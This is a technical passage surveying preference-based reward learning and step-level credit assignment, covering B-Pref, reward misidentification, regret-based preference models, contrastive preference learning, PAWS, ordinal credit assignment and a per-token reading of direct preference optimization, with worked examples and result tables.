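In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges with human-like failings. One gives more weight to later steps in a clip, so a step 20 before the end counts 12% as much as the last one. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third chooses randomly, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. Two leading algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the second and third judges. The algorithms' preference model matches the third judge exactly, so a correct model doesn't guarantee good results from a limited number of noisy labels. On a rival account, people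 judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available, rather than by summed reward.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

A reward can predict nearly all preferences correctly and still produce bad behaviour when a policy is trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with simulated preferences based on a known true reward. They replaced between 0% and 100% of a skilled policy's actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to random. Comparing every pair gave 52,326 labels. They fitted a summed reward to these labels, froze it, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

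| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the agent found behaviour that the learned reward wrongly scored as excellent. The bad policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the good one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. Poor training of the policies therefore doesn't explain the failures.

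In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions was about as good a predictor as the distance. A robot that minimises the signed difference moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the data. A small bonus for speed hardly affected the predictions, but an arm can make the bonus enormous by spinning very fast.

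These errors are worse than the ambiguity left by potential shaping, which never changes which policy is best, because the totals were wrong for behaviour outside the dataset. Tien and colleagues measured the errors with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping and scale. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect preferences on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the situations that the trained agents went on to visit (0.164 against 0.130). Checking predictions on more comparisons like those in the training data would not have exposed the problem.

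Adding labels solved only part of the problem. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching only rose from 0% to 1.3%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped a great deal in the reaching task, while removing relevant inputs greatly reduced success. In one version of the feeding task, success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward network's inputs left out the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed only for learning the reward.

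HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, its learned reward roughly agreed with the true reward, which depends mostly on one input, forward speed.

Tien and colleagues collected their comparisons before training the policies. In the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, people would soon have seen clips of the spinning arm and rejected them. The results are therefore most relevant to rewards learned from a fixed dataset.

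### Training a new agent from a frozen reward

Correcting the reward as the agent learns has its own weakness, because the reward needs to be right only about what the agent is doing at the time. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward and an agent together, froze the reward, and used it to train new agents from scratch on the same task.

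In HalfCheetah, they used 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips, and the judge chose according to the Bradley-Terry model. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, up to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The original agents performed better when they practised more, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

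McKinney and colleagues think the choice of clips explains this. After long practice, the original agent mostly runs well, so few comparisons include a beginner's clumsy movements. When the agent has practiced less, its clips cover the whole range from bad to good. Tien and colleagues succeeded with the same robot using trajectories that ranged from random to expert, which fits this explanation, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

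A small grid world with two rooms shows what can go wrong. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent stays there, so the comparisons contain little about the outer room, and the reward network may give some outer squares very high rewards by accident. A new agent may then head for those squares. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the accidental high rewards shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so their performance did not reveal the problem. More practice did not cause this harm in a simpler grid world, and McKinney and colleagues caution that all their tasks have simple rewards.

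An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward scores individual steps correctly. The scores are least reliable for steps the trained agent no longer takes, which include many of the mistakes an error-finding tool would need to detect.

### Token scores

When the method is applied to text, lengths vary and the state at each token becomes the entire prefix, so later steps no longer have to cancel. The network could put the whole score on the last token and fit the preferences equally well. Summing the rewards therefore does almost nothing by itself to identify the good and bad tokens. Any success depends on the network finding patterns that recur across many texts.

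Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, gave each token a reward between 0 and 1. Summing these rewards tends to favour longer texts. If every token gets a reward of 1, a text of 15 tokens scores 15 and one of 5 tokens scores 5. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried the average, a soft maximum (which mostly reflects the highest-reward tokens) and a soft minimum (which mostly reflects the lowest-reward tokens). They usually ranked three or five texts at a time with a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry loss.

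All the preferences came from automatic metrics. In one task, a small model wrote a five-token prompt to help a larger model classify text, and the preferred prompt was the one that gave the correct classes a wider probability margin. In the other, a model summarised news articles, and the preferences came from Meteor, which scores how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

Token rewards improved the results in both tasks. On film reviews, the learned prompts reached 92.6% accuracy, against 90.5% for RLPrompt, an earlier method that learns from a score for the whole prompt. The gap was wider with 20-token prompts, at 80.9% against 65.2%, although Yang and colleagues did not tune either method for that length. One of their long prompts repeated "Movie" and "Video" seven times each, which suggests that the token rewards did little to discourage repetition. In summarisation, replacing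 the token rewards with a single reward for the whole summary lowered the average ROUGE score, another measure of overlap, from 32.6 to 31.7 on one dataset and from 23.7 to 22.6 on another. Averaging the token rewards instead of summing them made less difference, raising the main ROUGE score on the first dataset by about a quarter of a point.

In the prompt task, Yang and colleagues trained each token on its own reward and ignored the rewards of later tokens, which makes correct placement more important. Potential shaping is harmless only when training also adds up the later rewards. If a faulty line earned +5 and the next line −5, this training would encourage the fault. The improvement is therefore indirect evidence that many token rewards were in useful places, but Yang and colleagues did not check this directly. In their human study, 20 people rated whole summaries of 100 articles, not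 individual tokens. Their summaries averaged 3.61 out of 5, against 3.29 for the best competing method.

### Segment and sentence scores

A token may be only a fragment of a word, which makes its contribution hard to define. Yin, Yang and colleagues scored short segments instead in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). They started a new segment wherever a language model was very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. They averaged the segment rewards to score a whole response, and trained the reward model on a large collection of public datasets, whose whole-response preferences they describe as human judgements. They then used the rewards to train the language model Phi-3-mini and tested it on three benchmarks in which another language model judges the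 responses.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

Scoring smaller units of text did not consistently help. Sentence-level rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval, and token-level rewards did worse on Arena-Hard. With a larger Llama model, however, token-level rewards did better on all three benchmarks.

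The advantage of segments also depended on adjusting the rewards after training the reward model. Averaging removes the bias towards long texts, but adding a constant to every segment's reward raises both averages equally, so the preferences cannot determine that constant. The language model then trains on the sum of the rewards, where a constant of 0.5 adds 5 points to a response of 10 segments and 15 points to a response of 30. Yin and colleagues corrected each reward using the typical mean and spread at its position in the response. Without correction, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, well below the result for whole-response rewards. The raw segment rewards were evidently not ready to use as step scores, and Yin and colleagues inspected them only in examples, such as a response about earthquakes in which repeated sentences got low rewards.

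Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, defined a sentence's score differently. A pre-trained program called SaT splits the response into sentences, and a special token marks the end of each. The reward model gives a score $R_i$ to the prefix ending with sentence $i$, and the sentence's score is the difference $R_i - R_{i-1}$. This has the same form as an advantage, but the training doesn't require $R_i$ to be the expected final reward of the prefix.

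Simply adding up the changes would not work. If the prefix scores are 0, 1, 3 and 2, the three sentences score +1, +2 and −1, and their sum is 2, the last prefix score minus the first. The scores in the middle cancel, so the preference would train only an ordinary model of the whole response. Qiu and colleagues therefore weight the sentences:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(R_i - R_{i-1}).$$

An attention mechanism sets each weight $w_i$ by comparing the prefix ending at that sentence with the complete response. Collecting terms gives each middle score $R_i$ a coefficient of $w_i - w_{i+1}$ in the total, so the preference trains middle scores only where neighbouring sentences have different weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.5 on the first two sentences, raising the score after the first sentence by 1 lowers the response's total by 0.3, because it reduces the second sentence's improvement,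 which has the larger weight. A model can therefore fit the preferences well without $R_i$ being a sensible score for an unfinished response.

Despite the paper's title, the training preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so they count as simulated judgements. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses to 64,000 prompts. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences, it beat a whole-response model by 2.7 percentage points on average and by more than 4 on reasoning. The model also beat the alternatives by more than 5 points when it was used to pick the best of 32 sampled responses to a prompt. Both tests use the response's combined score, so they measure how well the model ranks responses rather than how well it assigns credit within them.

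Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test of whether the sentence scores are useful. A language model trained on them won 58.5% of comparisons, judged by DeepSeek-V3, against one trained on whole-response rewards. Adjusting for length reduced this to 51.4%. A model trained with the same reward model, but given its combined score only at the end of the response, also did worse, winning 44.2% of comparisons, or 46.6% after the adjustment. The sentence scores seem to help training a little, though each result comes from a single random seed.

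Qiu and colleagues also took an ordinary whole-response model and scored each sentence by how much it changed the model's score. A language model trained this way lost 76.5% of comparisons with the one trained by their own method. Yin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used a whole-response model to score segments. A model trained only on complete responses can evidently be unreliable on unfinished ones. This is a problem for any method that calculates step scores from the model's scores for partial responses, but other methods divide its final score among the tokens instead.

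Qiu and colleagues did not check the sentence scores against human judgements of the sentences. They show one coloured example, a reply to a student thinking of dropping out of college. The two sentences of practical advice score high, and a third, which complains that school is dull, scores low.

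## Regret and contrastive preference learning

Adding up step rewards assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward collected in it. They may also care about where the clip starts and where it leads. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, yet most people would prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

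### Two models of the same choice

Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they score a clip differently. The summed-reward model uses $\sum_t r_t$. The regret model uses the negative of the regret, which is a sum of advantages:

$$-\text{regret} = \sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage under the best possible policy. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so a clip with only best actions has no regret.

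When actions have predictable results, the values in the middle of the clip cancel:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_n$ the last. The regret model therefore takes the summed reward and adds the change in value from start to end. The robot that walks away spends 2 points and finishes two steps further from its goal, so its regret is 4. The other robot's regret is 0, and the model predicts that people prefer its clip 98% of the time.

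The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it hits, while a second car avoids a crash but scrapes a wall. The first car has collected more reward because it hasn't touched a wall, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer it. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second. When luck is involved, the summed-reward model predicts a preference for a winning lottery ticket over no ticket, while the regret model still treats buying the ticket as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how the question is asked.

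For complete outputs from the same prompt, the two models make identical predictions. Both outputs start from the same value and can earn no more reward once they end, so each output's regret is a constant minus its total reward. Regret suggests a different way to divide credit among the steps, but one poorly suited to finding mistakes. A perfect writer could still correct the baker solution after the faulty line "48 + 18 = 66", so that line has no regret, and all the regret falls on the next line, which commits to the wrong answer.

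### What summed rewards leave undetermined

Knox and colleagues proved that in three situations even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy if the judge compares summed rewards.

- **The judge never makes mistakes.** Suppose a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays either 11 or −10, with equal chances. The judge ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. The ranking would be the same if the win paid 9, but the risky action would then lose 0.5 on average instead of gaining 0.5.
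- **Episodes vary in length.** The constant that clip comparisons can't detect then matters. Adding 2 to every step's reward would turn the delivery robot's penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1, and the robot would do best by never arriving.
- **Each clip has only one step.** The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, so they can't show how much later rewards should count. Knox and colleagues point out that this applies to the usual way of training language models, which treats a whole response as a single action.

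If the judge compares clips by regret instead, unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length are always enough to identify the best policies. Clips made up only of best actions tie for first place, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true step rewards can be recovered. It also assumes that the judge can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when the task is difficult.

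### Which model fits people better

To test the models on human judgement, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare clips of a van driving around a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs and bonuses depending on the road. The participants first learned these amounts by reading instructions and driving the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

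On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The gain is small, and both models left most of the variation unexplained. But when Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants still favoured the clip with the better change in value, so participants were evidently considering more than the reward in the clip.

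The regret model also needed fewer labels. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, and with 181 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without those pairs. However, the evidence comes from a single, predictable task in which people knew the exact value of everything on the map.

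### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The training procedure is the same under both models, so if people judge by regret, the network researchers call a reward model is an estimate of $A^*$. The fitted numbers alone don't show whether a step's score is its own reward or its full effect on the future.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies the effects of mistakenly using these advantages as rewards. The mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact, because they are the true rewards after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. Agents even learn faster from them than from the true rewards, because each advantage already accounts for future rewards.

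A learned estimate is safe if its highest score in every state is zero, as it is for the exact advantages, because always taking the highest-scoring action then earns the largest possible total. Training doesn't ensure this, because the comparisons give no information about a constant added to every score. If the scores along some loop add up to more than zero, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

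Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid worlds with simulated regret-based preferences. They compared agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the totals around loops correctly predicted which agent would do better. Extending the clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps moved the highest scores closer to zero but didn't remove the problem. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action is highest.

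### Deriving contrastive preference learning

Learning a reward from regret is awkward, because regret depends on the best policy, which changes every time training adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated the best policy's values in small grid worlds. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) skips learning a reward and trains the policy directly.

They start from the regret model, in which a clip's score is the sum of its advantages. They then borrow a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The policy maximises the expected value of

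$$\sum_t \big(r_t - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ favours more random behaviour. For the best policy $\pi^*$ in this modified problem, the advantage of an action is a constant times the logarithm of its probability:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

For example, if two actions are worth 2 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the value of the state, including the bonus for variety, is $\log(e^2 + e^0) \approx 2.13$. The advantages are therefore −0.13 and −2.13, which are the logarithms of the actions' probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12.

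Hejna and colleagues replace the advantages in the Bradley-Terry loss with these log-probabilities. For a preferred clip $c^+$ and a rejected clip $c^-$, and leaving out discounting, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{c^+} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{c^-} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in the preferred clip, and 0.5 and 0.1 to the two in the rejected clip. The products are 0.20 and 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the model predicts that the judge chooses the preferred clip with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, and the loss is 0.22. Training makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. Direct preference optimization uses a similar substitution for language models.

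Using probabilities also removes the arbitrary constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model, the method recovers the best policy and therefore the exact advantage of every step. The proof removes steps from the end of each clip one at a time, using the fact that the probabilities of all possible last actions sum to 1. This requires comparisons of every possible clip, which is a much stronger condition than having labels on complete outputs.

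### Why many policies fit the same labels

With limited data, the loss can have many equally good solutions. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The dataset compares only the first two actions, and the judge prefers each of them equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the third action, which nobody has judged. Real tasks have far more combinations of state and action than comparisons, so the loss usually has many solutions there too.

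Hejna and colleagues address this problem by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss on each comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. Lowering the probability of both compared actions by the same factor now raises the loss, so the policy stays closer to behaviour in the dataset.

The correction makes the policy safer to use but makes its step scores harder to interpret. It favours actions in the dataset, even those from rejected clips, so a high log-probability may reflect whether the action appears in the dataset as well as how good it is.

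### Results on robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. They simulated the labels by using an expert policy to estimate the regret of each 64-step clip. The main competitor, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same labels and then trained a policy on it.

With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to the positions of objects, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the robot had to work from images, it was about equal to the main earlier method on this dataset. With fewer clips but a label for every possible pair, it did better on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. It also trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. Because the simulated judge followed the regret model, these results show how well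 the method works when its main assumption holds.

The method had mixed results with human labels. Hejna and colleagues used existing datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences for each simulated walking or hopping task. They first trained a model to predict preferences between whole clips and used it to label many more pairs. The method scored higher than P-IQL on one hopping dataset (109.1 against 88.6) but lower on one walking dataset (48.3 against 71.6). One person had labelled that walking dataset using rules planned in advance, and Hejna and colleagues suspect the rules didn't match the regret model. None of these tests checked whether the method scored individual steps correctly.

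### PAWS: keeping the score on the whole clip

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) question whether methods should use single-step scores at all. Most methods train a network on sums over whole clips, which leaves the scores of individual steps ambiguous, and then use it to score one step at a time. Taranovic and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and use. The PAWS method has three stages.

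1. It trains an advantage network $A_\phi$ on pairs of clips, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the summed advantages.
2. It gives each clip $c$ a weight of $e^{A_\phi(c)/\kappa}$, where $A_\phi(c)$ is the clip's total advantage. A small $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on the best clips.
3. It trains the policy to imitate the actions in all the clips, and every action in a clip gets the clip's full weight.

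Taranovic and colleagues choose $\kappa$ by setting an effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of clip $i$. Three clips have an effective size of 3 if their weights are equal, and about 2 if their advantages are 2, 1 and 0 and $\kappa = 1$. For the MetaWorld tasks, they set the effective size to 10% of the dataset.

They tested PAWS on ten MetaWorld tasks, using clips from four policies that ranged from poor to expert. They again simulated the preferences, this time from the expert policy's log-probabilities. The table gives average success rates over ten runs per task. It includes PAWS with two kinds of advantage network, a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that takes the whole clip as input.

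| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| Same network, single-step weights | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| Same transformer, single-step weights | 44% | 63% |

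Replacing clip weights with single-step weights lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the transformer once on 64-step clips, then weighted progressively shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

The simple network scores each step separately both during and after training, so single steps are a familiar kind of input. It still did much worse with single-step weights. The main problem is therefore probably that the labels constrain only the sums, although unfamiliar inputs may add to the problem for the transformer.

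The data also favoured whole-clip weights, because each clip came from a single policy and a good clip therefore consisted mostly of good actions. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when good and bad actions alternate, and they list this as a limitation of PAWS. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem often mixes correct and faulty steps. In the baker problem, PAWS would give the correct first line of solution B the same low weight as the faulty second line.

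Taranovic and colleagues also compared how the trained policies and the expert ranked the actions within a clip by likelihood. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for PAWS and 0.05 for single-step weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even the PAWS policies recovered little of the expert's ordering.

In a small test with human labels, ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks. PAWS with the simple network opened a door 86.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the best competing method and 55.6% for contrastive preference learning. On the button-pressing task, it succeeded 56.2% of the time, barely more than the best competitor's 55.2%.

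### Ordinal credit assignment: a new comparison at each step

Another way to avoid ambiguous step scores is to collect more specific labels. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, runs several trajectories from the same starting state and compares them at chosen time steps. The label at step $t$ records which trajectory did better from step $t$ onward. The comparisons allow ties and leave out trajectories that have already ended.

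An action's score is its trajectory's average result in these comparisons. If a trajectory wins five comparisons, loses one and ties one, the action at that step scores $(5 - 1)/7 \approx 0.57$. Each chosen step has its own labels, so the method doesn't have to divide a single label among all the steps. Eight trajectories require 28 comparisons per time step, though comparing them only every tenth step usually worked almost as well.

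At a given time step, one trajectory may already be in a better position than another, so the fact that it wins the comparison doesn't prove that its next action was good. Yu therefore trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the result of each comparison from the two states alone, and subtracts this prediction from the actual result. In most experiments a program generated the labels from the true reward. The table gives average final rewards over ten runs.

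| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at each step | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 |
| Comparisons at each step, with critic | 2,196 | 2,114 | 258 |
| Reward model learned from the same comparisons | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | 1,310 | 2,564 | 102 |

Step-level comparisons helped most in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. In Hopper, whole-trajectory comparisons had the highest average, though results varied widely between runs. In HalfCheetah, an agent trained on the true reward scored 4,488, about twice as much as the version with the critic.

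Yu also tried letting a learned model supply the step scores directly, without the observed comparisons. On HalfCheetah, this agent learned fastest at first, then got steadily worse and finished at 798, while the model's accuracy at predicting comparisons stayed at about 67%. The policy had found actions that the model overrated, which accuracy on pairs of states couldn't reveal.

In a five-run pilot, a language model judged the landings and was also told that the craft should finish on the left half of the pad. Of the episodes that didn't crash, 99% ended on the left, but the agent landed in only 27% of all episodes, compared with 92% when the labels came from the true objective. Nearly every attempt crashed early in training, and the judge did no better than chance at telling similar crashes apart.

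The extra labels would add little if the only reward were for a checked final answer. The part of a solution from line 2 or line 3 onward would then earn the same reward as the whole solution, so the baker's solution A would beat B whether the comparison started at line 1, 2 or 3. A critic could still distinguish between the lines, because it would already predict that B would lose after the faulty second line and so would assign little blame to the third.

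## Direct preference optimization read as a score for each token

Contrastive preference learning uses the log-probability of each action as its advantage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training language models on preferences, does something very similar with text by comparing each token's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

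### Deriving the loss

DPO grew out of a method with two stages. The first stage trains a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second trains the language model $\pi$ to earn high rewards while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This problem has an exact solution:

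$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, but DPO never needs it. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

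The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. With the current model in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

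A small $\beta$ requires large changes in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one still gives the preference a probability of only 53%. To reach 75%, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A preferred response of 300 tokens could account for all of that growth with an increase of less than 4% in each token's probability.

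A language model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens to get the probability of a response, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Each term is a log-ratio reward, where $s_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

### Each token's log-ratio as an advantage

The original derivation treats a whole response as a single action, so it gives no reason to interpret the individual terms. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason by deriving the same loss with each token as an action.

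Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn from prefix $s$ after paying the KL penalty. The best policy then chooses token $a$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after the token. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

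The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus the change in value, which is its advantage under the best policy. Adding the change in value is potential shaping, so it doesn't change comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent any set of token rewards in this form.

The scores of a given model may still be untrustworthy, because Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model, even a badly trained one, is the best policy for some reward function. A bad model's log-ratios are exact advantages for a reward that nobody wants. They also note that how closely the log-ratios match the advantages for the true reward depends on the training data.

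### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, the first A or B and the second C or D. The reference model writes AC, AD, BC and BD equally often. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reward be $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for AC and 0 for the rest. A Bradley-Terry judge would prefer AC to any other response 75% of the time.

The best policy triples the weight of AC and rescales, giving AC a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. These determine the token probabilities.

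| Token | Reference model | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | +0.288 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.405 |
| C after A | 1/2 | 3/4 | +0.405 |
| D after A | 1/2 | 1/4 | −0.693 |
| C or D after B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A gets credit because the rewarded response, AC, is still possible after it, and C then gets credit for completing that response. After B, the next token doesn't affect the reward, so both options score 0. The log-ratios add up to 0.693 for AC and −0.405 for every other response. The difference between these sums, 1.10, equals the true difference in reward.

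Potential shaping would normally allow other splits. For example, adding 0.1 to the score of A and subtracting 0.1 from the scores of C and D after A leaves every total unchanged. But the model would then have to choose C after A with probability 0.679 and D with probability 0.226, which add up to only 0.905. Any other shift at that prefix also fails, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Once the comparisons determine all four totals up to a constant, only one split is compatible with probabilities that sum to 1.

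### Why training may not find that split

The argument holds only if the dataset includes comparisons among all four responses. If it only compares AC with BD, different policies fit it equally well. One policy picks A 75% of the time and copies the reference model for the second token, which puts the whole margin on the first token (+0.405 for A and −0.693 for B). Another picks A and B equally often, then picks C 75% of the time after either, which puts the whole margin on the second token. Both policies give AC three times the probability of BD, so they have the same loss.

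Real datasets are much closer to this case than to the full set of comparisons, so the starting model, the network and the length of training determine how the score is split among the tokens. When the labels come from checking answers, training never reaches an exact optimum, because a wider margin always lowers the loss.

Even at the exact optimum, the lowest score can fall on a later step than the one a human would blame. In the baker problem, with the original policy as the reference model, a reward of 1 for a right answer and $\beta = 1$, the faulty line "48 + 18 = 66" gets −0.69 and the next line, which commits to the wrong answer, gets −0.16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are −0.21 and −0.77. As $\beta$ shrinks, the scores approach regret, which is all on the later line. The split depends on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$, and several of the experiments below use a $\beta$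 of 0.1 or less.

### Edited summaries and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model that they had trained with DPO on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position, and computed the log-ratio of every token. The scores for both false statements stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the same scores. In two more examples, the scores stood out for a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong in the summaries.

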